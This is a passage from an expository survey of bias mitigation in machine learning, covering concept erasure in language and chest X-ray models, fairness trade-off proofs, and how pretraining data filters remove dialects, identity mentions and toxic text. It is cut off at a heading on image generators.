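The erasure greatly changed the upstream bias but hardly changed the gaps that appeared after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she", however strongly the researchers applied the erasure. A model with no pretraining developed similar gaps. Across professions, they correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, so the fine-tuning data alone was enough to produce most of the pattern.

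A regression supported the same conclusion. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in a profession was associated with a 6.5% increase in the model's success on women's biographies relative to men's, while a large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, the pretrained model's bias mattered somewhat more, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

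Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data, but this barely affected the pretrained model. The gaps with and without balancing correlated at 0.94. The share of women in a profession is therefore probably a proxy for other differences in how people write about women and men, much as skis and grass remained after researchers had balanced photographs by their labels.

The study covers one model and two tasks, and the erasure was followed by training that could undo it. An eraser placed between a frozen network and the final classifier remains in effect. The newer *LEACE* experiment used this arrangement, and its results with a refitted classifier suggest that erasure can have a lasting effect there, but a much smaller one than the first measurement implied. Developers can also edit a language model's internal activations while it runs, so that no later training undoes the change.

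### Erasing without gender labels

All of these erasers need examples labelled with the attribute, which many organisations don't have. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the labels with people's descriptions of themselves. The study used four communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the task was to predict whether readers would find an answer helpful. Many users write a short profile that mentions their job, education or native language.

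Their method, H-SAL, converts both the answer and its author's profile into lists of numbers. It calculates how each number for the answers varies with each number for the profiles, finds the k directions in the answers that vary most with the profiles, and subtracts them:

new x = x − U Uᵀ x

The columns of U are the k directions. Nobody has to specify which attributes they represent, so one edit can act on gender, country and reputation at once. In many of the tests, this edit reduced differences between groups of users, sometimes more than erasure with explicit labels did. It could also make predictions of helpfulness less accurate.

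Part of that loss may be unavoidable. A degree in linguistics mentioned in a profile may reveal something about the user's background, but it is also a reason to expect a good answer about English grammar. The method can also miss an attribute that profiles seldom reveal. Shao and colleagues still needed labels to check whether the differences had shrunk. They inferred gender by matching users' display names against official records of baby names in England and Wales, which can produce the same kind of error as estimating race from surnames.

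## Chest X-rays: erasing an attribute that is correlated with the diagnosis

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists generally believe that they themselves can't. A network that diagnoses disease from X-rays alone may therefore still learn information about race that could be erased. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94–0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.96–0.98 on the other collections. It was lower for mammograms, at 0.81.

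### Looking for the cue

The researchers then tested possible explanations, using either the suspected cue alone or images from which they had removed it.

| Suspected cue | What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| body size | body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| breast density | density and age | 0.61 |
| disease | the diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| disease | X-rays of patients with no findings | 0.94 |
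| bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| several of these together | age, sex, diagnoses and body size | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these comes close to explaining the performance on full X-rays. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the training data had the same distribution of diseases in every group. This result is harder to interpret because balancing the data this way usually means discarding images, so the smaller training set may account for some of the drop.

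Gichoya and colleagues also looked for the cue in particular parts of the image. Networks could still predict race when a low-pass filter removed fine detail, until the blurring was severe. They could also predict it when a high-pass filter removed coarse shapes and left images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and was still better than guessing at 4 by 4. Adding noise reduced the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring reduced it to 0.64–0.72. When the researchers cut each X-ray into nine squares, networks could usually predict race almost as well from a single square as from the whole image.

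Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making such models "colorblind" may be impossible because there is no identifiable feature to remove, though they acknowledge that many features together could be partly responsible for the models' ability to predict race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found weaker results for heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from these videos, but predicted race less accurately and did not do so reliably at other institutions. The paper's experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from known differences between patient groups.

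### Does the diagnosis use it?

A network that can learn to predict race might not use race to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested whether diagnostic networks had learned race by training a probe to predict it from the networks' representations. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) ran the same test on networks that could not have learned race from X-rays. They used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

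| What the frozen network had learned | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| to diagnose disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| to diagnose disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| to name objects in everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never been trained on X-rays, yet race could be predicted from its representation as accurately as from the diagnostic network's. The test therefore mostly measures how much information about race remains after any reasonable network processes an X-ray.

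A representation can reveal race even when the diagnosis doesn't depend on race. Suppose, for example, that the representation contains two independent numbers, a and b, with equal variance. If the diagnosis depends on a + b and race can be read from a − b, a probe can find race in the representation. But a + b and a − b are uncorrelated, so race doesn't help to predict the diagnosis.

Glocker and colleagues also compared errors between groups. With one cut-off for all patients, the CheXpert model wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of the X-rays of Black patients that had a finding, compared with 20% for White patients. This difference disappeared when they resampled the test data so that the groups had equal numbers, similar ages and equal rates of disease. A difference remained for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients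 and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after it. The researchers found no strong evidence that race information caused the remaining difference, although some statistical tests suggested an association between race and the model's outputs.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found more evidence that encoding an attribute is connected to unequal errors between groups. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the attribute and the training method. For each model, they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute and how much more often the model overlooked disease in one group than in another. These correlated at 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting pneumothorax,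 or air between the lung and the chest wall. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a similar comparison as a general test for shortcuts.

A correlation across models is better evidence than a single successful probe, but a training setting could affect both measurements without one causing the other. Removing the attribute and checking whether the diagnosis changes is a more direct test. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and six pretrained networks. They subtracted the part of each representation that a linear regression could predict from the attribute, then retrained a linear classifier for each finding.

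| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average loss of AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The loss depended mainly on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding, which explained about half of the variation. The probe's success explained very little of the rest.

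Removing race also failed to close the racial gap. Among four racial groups, the difference between the highest and lowest AUC was 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 after it. Some of this gap is probably noise, since the comparison uses only the highest and lowest scores and some of the groups were small. Averaged over all models and findings, the groups' AUCs ranged from 0.752 to 0.767.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Yang and colleagues. Kim and colleagues compared AUCs, whereas Yang and colleagues counted errors at a cut-off. A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more sick people in one of them. Kim and colleagues also removed only linear information about race, and a small neural network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91.

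Newer models also show disparities. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found larger gaps between groups in a model that links X-rays with text than among board-certified radiologists. The model missed disease more often in groups such as Black women. Kim and colleagues tested CheXzero, a model from that study, and found that linearly removing race lowered its AUC by only 0.0013, although its racial gap was 0.059.

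### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

Yang and colleagues also tested whether developers can correct the gaps. One model missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and 80–100. Training with Group DRO or an adversarial branch closed most of these gaps on new patients from the same collection, while overall AUC stayed similar.

The corrections involved a tradeoff, because for "no finding" the models with the most equal error rates tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites Chouldechova's proof of a related conflict for yes-or-no predictions. When base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect classifier cannot both make each type of error equally often in the two groups and have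 its positive predictions be correct equally often.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate on the Boston data were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere. It was negative for five combinations and positive but below 0.5 for another three. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere.

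This can happen because a model's error rate may change more for one group than another on a new hospital's data. One "no finding" model trained on CheXpert overlooked disease about equally often in women and men. On MIMIC-CXR, its error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points.

Developers usually have to choose a model before seeing data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing, across 42 combinations of outside data, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training also had the smallest average gap of the training methods they compared. These results are the best evidence here for removing demographic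 information, but they are averages, so a hospital would still have to test the model on its own patients.

### The price of equal predictions

Removing the information completely has the same problem as the perfect adversarial branch described earlier. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if predictions are independent of the group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

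Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease. If a model gives the same share of each group a positive prediction, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.2. If that share is 20%, the model must miss at least a third of the sick people in A (10% of the group) and raise false alarms for at least 10% of B. If the share is 30%, it can be right about everyone in A but must be wrong about at least 20% of B.

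The bound is weaker if independence is only approximate. If the shares of positive predictions may differ by up to 0.05, the error rates in the example must still add up to at least 0.15.

With exact independence, at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The overall error rate can be much lower. If group B makes up 5% of patients, a model that is right about everyone in A and wrong about 20% of B has an overall error rate of 1%.

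In the MIMIC-CXR data that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of White patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients' X-rays showed an effusion. If predictions were independent of race, the error rates for the two groups, measured against the recorded labels, would therefore add up to at least 11 percentage points. The Black patients were a few years younger on average, which may explain part of the difference in effusion rates, but this minimum applies whatever the cause.

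Zhao and Gordon also prove that if the best rules for predicting the target are similar in both groups, learning a representation independent of the group helps make the error rates similar. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* treats equal error rates as a goal in itself. A perfect predictor meets this goal even when the groups have different base rates, whereas requiring independence would rule that predictor out.

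### Why linear erasure weakens the diagnosis

The bound applies to predictions that are independent of the group. Linear erasers such as LEACE make a weaker guarantee, that the groups have equal mean representations, so they need a separate proof. He et al. provided one in November 2026.

Write Y for the diagnosis, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, and Z for the attribute, also 1 or 0. A share π₁ of the people with Z = 1 are ill, and a share π₀ of those with Z = 0. The difference in base rates is β = π₁ − π₀. Suppose a representation X meets two conditions:

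1. Among people with the same diagnosis, the mean does not depend on the attribute. It is m₁ for everyone who is ill and m₀ for everyone who is healthy.
2. The overall means of the two groups are equal, as LEACE requires.

Each group's mean is a mixture of m₁ and m₀, so the first condition gives

E[X | Z = 1] = π₁m₁ + (1 − π₁)m₀ = m₀ + π₁(m₁ − m₀)

E[X | Z = 0] = π₀m₁ + (1 − π₀)m₀ = m₀ + π₀(m₁ − m₀)

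Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0] = β(m₁ − m₀)

The second condition makes the left side zero. If β is not zero, m₁ must equal m₀, so ill and healthy people have the same mean representation. The theorem on linear guardedness then implies that no linear predictor of the diagnosis can do better than a constant guess.

A developer who wants to keep a linear signal about the diagnosis must therefore give up one of the conditions. LEACE gives up the first. With the earlier base rates of 30% and 10%, a representation consisting of a single number, 1 for ill people and 0 for healthy people, has group means of 0.3 and 0.1. One way to equalise them is to subtract 0.2 from the number for everyone in the first group, which gives its ill members 0.8 and its healthy members −0.2. People with the same diagnosis now have different numbers depending on their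 group, which they didn't before. The distance between an ill person from the first group and a healthy person from the second also falls from 1 to 0.8. With a β of 0.77, it would be only 0.23.

A more powerful eraser would not remove this conflict. He et al. prove that if the whole representation is independent of the attribute and β isn't zero, any score computed from it, linear or nonlinear, that carries information about the diagnosis must also depend on the attribute among people with the same diagnosis.

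### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose keeping the first condition and giving up the second. Their *task-conditional* eraser, TC-LEACE, works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples by diagnosis.
2. In each part, measure how every number in the representation varies with the attribute. This gives one direction for ill people and one for healthy people.
3. Remove both directions, using the same whitening as LEACE to change the representation as little as possible.

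Fitting the eraser requires labels for both the diagnosis and the attribute. After that, the same formula applies to every patient, so a hospital can use it without knowing a new patient's diagnosis or attribute.

The diagnosis can still help predict the attribute after erasure. If a disease is more common in one group, anyone who can read the disease from the representation can better guess the group. The eraser is designed to keep this link, because removing it would also remove information about the disease. Nonlinear traces of the attribute can also remain among people with the same diagnosis.

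The experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain that air. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without one, so β, the difference between the two rates, was about 0.77. A chest tube is a clinical attribute, not a social one, but the proof uses only the base rates, so it would be the same for race or sex.

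The tube is also a known shortcut. A classifier that relies on tubes can do well on average while missing patients with an untreated pneumothorax. The table therefore includes a separate score for X-rays without tubes.

| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| the same, X-rays without tubes only | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
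| pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| the same, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused in the linear classifier, without making the tube much easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. But neither method hid the tube well, because a small neural network could still find much of the information about tubes after either edit. That network also lost little accuracy on pneumothorax.

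The fourth row shows how well classifiers predict the tube across all patients, an ordinary test that can mislead. After LEACE, they reached an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.5 + β/2, or about 0.886, that the diagnosis alone would give. The next row shows that the representation still reveals something about tubes beyond the diagnosis, but an auditor who saw only the fourth row might conclude otherwise. By this test, TC-LEACE would also look leakier than LEACE, because the score includes what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

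Small samples also limit the method. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so the researchers had little data for estimating one of the two directions. Among X-rays without a pneumothorax, a linear classifier could detect tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). When the researchers fitted and tested the eraser on the same representations, the score after TC-LEACE fell to 0.502, close to guessing. Developers who want to erase race within a rare disease would have the same difficulty, particularly for small racial groups.

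Another method, which subtracts the overall difference between patients with and without tubes, did more harm than good. It requires knowing whether each patient has a tube. Because most of that difference came from pneumothorax, subtracting it added a new trace of the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A neural network's AUC for detecting the tube rose by 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the representation.

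To see how the results depend on β, He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs, using four pretrained networks. Each pair had a target attribute and an attribute to erase, such as smiling and high cheekbones (β = 0.68). After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the erased attribute among people with the same target label, with average AUCs of 0.86–0.90.

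Most pairs were weakly correlated, and for those TC-LEACE had little or no advantage. For the most strongly correlated third, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused when a linear classifier compared people who differed in the erased attribute. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. He and colleagues could also estimate LEACE's loss from the original representations, so a developer can check whether the correlation is strong enough to matter before erasing anything.

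Race is usually much less correlated with a diagnosis than chest tubes are. With the effusion rates of 27% and 16%, β has a magnitude of 0.11, so erasing race from the whole population would reduce a linear classifier's performance far less than erasing tubes did. But the estimate of β and the task-conditional eraser both rely on the recorded diagnoses being correct. In MIMIC-CXR, a computer program extracted these diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook effusions more often in Black patients, part of the recorded difference is an error, and an eraser that works within each diagnosis will preserve it, just as matching patients by the cost of their care would have preserved unequal treatment.

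## Web text: filtering what a language model reads

Erasure comes after a network has learned an unwanted pattern. Developers of language models can also act earlier and delete text before training starts.

A language model does most of its learning in *pretraining*, when it is trained to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Post-training* then shapes how the model responds to users. Filters run before both stages. A program first extracts the text of each page and discards pages in the wrong language, near-copies and pages without usable sentences. The filters then delete other text, usually a whole page at a time.

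### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a *blocklist*, which deletes every document that contains a listed word. A *toxicity classifier* instead scores each document, and the developer deletes everything above a chosen cut-off. A common choice is the Perspective API, which gives scores from 0 to 1 and was trained on online comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity.

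A *quality classifier* learns to tell trusted text from ordinary web pages, and the developer keeps the pages it rates most similar to the trusted text. For GPT-3, OpenAI's trusted text included Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts.

Outsiders often can't check what a filter did. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers had not released the code needed to repeat their filtering. Recent reports also tend to describe the filtering only vaguely. Most of the evidence about filtering therefore comes from public collections of text and from models that researchers trained themselves.

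### What a blocklist removes

The best-studied blocklist is the one used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google built from Common Crawl to train its T5 model. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was first compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocompletions. The list contains slurs and words such as "porn" and "sex".

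A false alarm in C4 removes a whole document, rather than one suggestion as in autocompletion. Suppose one word in 10,000 is on the list, and that listed words occur at random. A page of 100 words then has a 1% chance of deletion, and a chapter of 5,000 words has a 39% chance. This effect of document length may explain why the list removed about 8% of documents but 21% of the data when Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, applied it to their own copy of C4.

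The list doesn't affect all groups equally. Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed documents mentioning minority identities. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested it on Common Crawl sentences that named a person. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, compared with 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men with origins in formerly colonised countries. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the full sample. Some of the difference therefore comes from removals that the list's makers intended.

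The list flagged some harmless text. "Dick" was among the five words that most often triggered it, and since every sentence in the sample named somebody, some of the matches were presumably references to men called Dick. A second list, meant to catch hate speech, often flagged the phrase "married to".

Quality classifiers removed far more text, and more mentions of men than of women. They also cannot replace a toxicity filter. A classifier that used Wikipedia as its trusted text kept about 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the sentences the other filters had flagged as harmful.

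### Flagged sentences that people would keep

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three *guardrails*, models that check a finished system's inputs and outputs for harmful content. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged mentions of transgender people more often. Of the other three pretraining filters, two flagged the groups at nearly equal rates, and the hate-speech list flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often.

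These percentages are much higher than the earlier ones because they cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. That also makes them hard to compare between groups. Suppose the blocklist flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a second filter flags another 20 about the first group but only 5 about the second. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is 50% for the first group and 80% for the second, although it treats them identically. Similarly, the blocklist's rate of 99.3% for mentions of Central Americans is a share of the flagged sentences about them, not of all sentences about them. The earlier figures for women and men avoid this problem because they cover all the sentences that named somebody.

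Stranisci and colleagues also had people weigh the harm of keeping each of 500 sentences against the harm of removing it. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. For example, a toxicity classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so clear-cut cases were underrepresented and the 88.5% is not an error rate for the web as a whole. The annotators were two linguistics students, who agreed with each other 85% of the time. Their judgments show that the filters delete some harmless text, but a larger and more varied group might judge harmfulness differently.

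### A dialect that mostly disappears

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public collections of pretraining text for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, in which "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. An automatic classifier found AAL in only 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama, a collection designed to imitate the data behind Meta's LLaMA model. The highest share was 0.18%, in a later version of RedPajama with relatively little filtering. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, had 0.0009%.

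The C4 blocklist removed 37% of the documents that the classifier marked as AAL, but only 8% of documents overall. Without the list, C4 has 395 million documents, including 447,032 marked as AAL. With it, C4 has 365 million, including 280,604 marked as AAL. Hip-hop lyrics often contain swearing, but those that Deas and colleagues could identify account for only about a fifth of the lost AAL documents.

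Newer filters show a similar tendency. The researchers ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web documents in AAL and in the mainstream English associated with White Americans. Thirteen gave the AAL documents lower average scores, which makes the filters more likely to delete them. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as trusted text, so filters that compare text to an encyclopedia don't always score AAL lower.

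Filters only partly explain why everyday African American Language (AAL) is scarce in training data. Most filters scored transcripts of natural AAL conversation above AAL tweets and lyrics, but few such transcripts exist online, so everyday AAL would be scarce even without filtering.

The counts are uncertain. The classifier learned from tweets, and when native speakers checked a sample of C4 documents that it had marked as AAL, they found features of the dialect in only 23–45%, depending on the classifier's confidence. The lowest figure came from the documents it was most confident about. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The annotators thought that about half of the texts that did contain AAL features were probably not by native speakers. Some were by companies imitating the dialect on social media.

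Including more AAL in the data would not necessarily represent its speakers better. The annotators judged that about a quarter of the AAL texts left in C4 after filtering reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict.

### What filtering does to the model

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on differently selected data to see how filters change a model's behaviour. They measured how often each model produced toxic text, how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning, and how well it answered questions on other subjects. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

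| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| toxicity classifier, cut-off 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| toxicity classifier, cut-off 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| quality classifier, strictest setting | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| removing the *least* toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

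The strictest toxicity filter halved models' toxic output, which is the result many developers care about most. But it also made models worse at recognising toxicity, and a company that wants to use a model to moderate comments needs that ability. The blocklist discarded 21% of the data for about the same benefit as the classifier, which discarded 14%.

The halving may overstate the benefit, because the Perspective API both filtered the data and scored the outputs. If the API wrongly rates harmless text about some group as toxic, the filter removes that text, the model produces less of it, and measured toxicity falls. This can't explain the whole effect, since the blocklist, which doesn't depend on the API, also lowered toxic output.

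Quality filtering increased toxic output, and books are one likely reason. Books resemble the trusted text, which itself includes books, but they also contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources Longpre and colleagues examined.

Developers usually justify quality filters by the better performance in the last column, but that benefit may disappear as models grow. Mohri and Duchi (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough computing power, models performed best with no filter, and that large, sufficiently trained models even benefited from text considered low quality. If so, a developer with a large computing budget gains little performance from a quality filter that also removes a dialect.

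### Keeping toxic text on purpose

The loss of recognition suggests that if a model needs toxic text to learn what toxicity is, training on more of it might make toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

Their argument starts from the idea that a network represents each feature of a text, such as toxicity or the topic of medicine, as a direction in its representations. A network has more features than its representations have numbers, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

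entanglement of i = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. If N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) M))

or more. For three features in two dimensions, this is 0.5. Entanglement matters to anyone who wants to edit the network. If toxicity and medicine overlap by 0.8, then moving a representation one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from medicine. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect is an eighth as large.

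In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, rare sequences became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of them. Li and colleagues reasoned that a filtered corpus contains too little toxic text for a model to learn a separate direction for toxicity.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. Every version received the same amount of text from C4, plus between 0% and 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Probes for toxicity became more accurate with 25% 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average.

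*Steering* the models had the larger effect. The researchers chose 30 of the network's attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and found the direction in each that separated toxic from harmless text. While the model generated text, they shifted these heads' outputs away from the toxic side. The table gives the Perspective API's average toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts, and the model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

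| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the weakly steered C4 model, and its loss was almost the same. It was also less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model on the first set of prompts, but not on the second. Strong steering lowered toxicity the most but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

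The advantage also appeared with DPO, a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts was 38.9 for the C4 model and 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan text. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the model with 4chan text had almost no advantage, with the scores at 39.3 and 37.6 respectively.

These are small models, trained on 20–26 billion tokens. A larger model has more dimensions and can learn from rarer examples, so it might form a clear direction for toxicity without any added 4chan text. The benefit also shrank when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. The approach is better suited to a company that controls the finished system than to one that publishes its model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can turn off the steering,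 which leaves the more toxic model.

The experiment also concerns only toxicity. A polite sentence can express a stereotype, and neither Longpre's nor Li's measurements would register it.

### Topics that filters can remove

Filtering has worked much better for removing knowledge of a specific subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, which they chose as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

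Instead of deleting whole documents, they filtered individual tokens:

1. An existing language model's internal features provided labels showing which tokens in a sample of documents were medical. The labels covered phrases as well as keywords, so all of "insert the catheter" counted.
2. A small classifier learned from these labels to mark medical tokens in the full training data, using the words on both sides. It could therefore treat "virus" differently in a text about computers.
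3. During pretraining, a placeholder replaced each marked token, and the model did not learn to predict it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little accuracy in biology and none in subjects further from medicine. The effect grew with the size of the model, although they warn that much larger models might learn from the few passages a filter misses.

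In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) similarly filtered text related to biological weapons, but by whole document. Rathi and Radford report that the resulting 6.9-billion-weight model was about ten times as resistant to later training on the removed subject as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. The model could still use such information when given it in the prompt.

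The models without medical knowledge were also easy to control, which seems to contradict the results on toxicity. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, the one with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused anything else. Their explanation is that a model trained without medical data can refuse medical questions by telling unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. Toxic text, however, mostly consists of familiar words in a different context, so the model needs examples to learn the difference.

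### Why associations are harder to filter

Knowledge of medicine depends on how much medical text the model trains on. A social association, such as the one between nurses and women, depends on a proportion. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences that refer to a nurse with a pronoun, 900 with "she" and 100 with "he". A model that learns these frequencies will use "she" 90% of the time. A developer could try several filters:

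- Deleting nine tenths of the sentences at random leaves 90 with "she" and 10 with "he". The model has less text about nursing to learn from, but the proportion is still 90%.
- Deleting 45 openly sexist sentences, all with "she", leaves 855 and 100. The proportion falls to 89.5%.
- Deleting 800 of the sentences with "she" brings the proportion to 50%, but almost all of the deleted sentences are harmless.

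As with gradient routing, medical passages are easy to mark, but the association between "nurse" and "she" is hard to mark because a sentence like "the nurse said she would call back" is a problem only in combination with hundreds of similar ones. Rathi and Radford could compensate for an inaccurate classifier by deleting more text, since a large enough model still learned the other subjects from what remained. Deleting more text helps with an association only if it changes the proportion of nurses who are called "she".

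Filtering tokens would waste less text, because a developer could keep the sentence and only stop the model from learning to predict "she" in it. But names, mentions of husbands and descriptions of clothes would still connect nurses with women, much as children and skis still revealed gender in the balanced photographs. The developer would have to find all of these cues for every occupation, and then do the same for race, religion and class.

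If ordinary sentences carry these associations, models should learn them early, because such sentences are common in the data. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of language models from different stages of training. They found that biases appeared very early in pretraining and that their overall level then stayed stable, even through post-training. This timing doesn't prove where the biases come from, but it makes rare, extreme pages an unlikely main source.

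Developers can also change a proportion by adding text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared adding text with filtering for a different diffuse pattern, the effect of writing about AI on a language model's own behaviour. Adding artificial examples of good behaviour worked nearly as well alone as with filtering, and the study concluded that the small extra benefit did not justify the effort of filtering or the risk of losing useful data. For the nurses, a developer could add 800 sentences with "he" without deleting any. The developer would have to do the same for the other cues and decide what the proportion should be, since most nurses are women.

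## Image generators: filtering, reweighting and rewriting prompts

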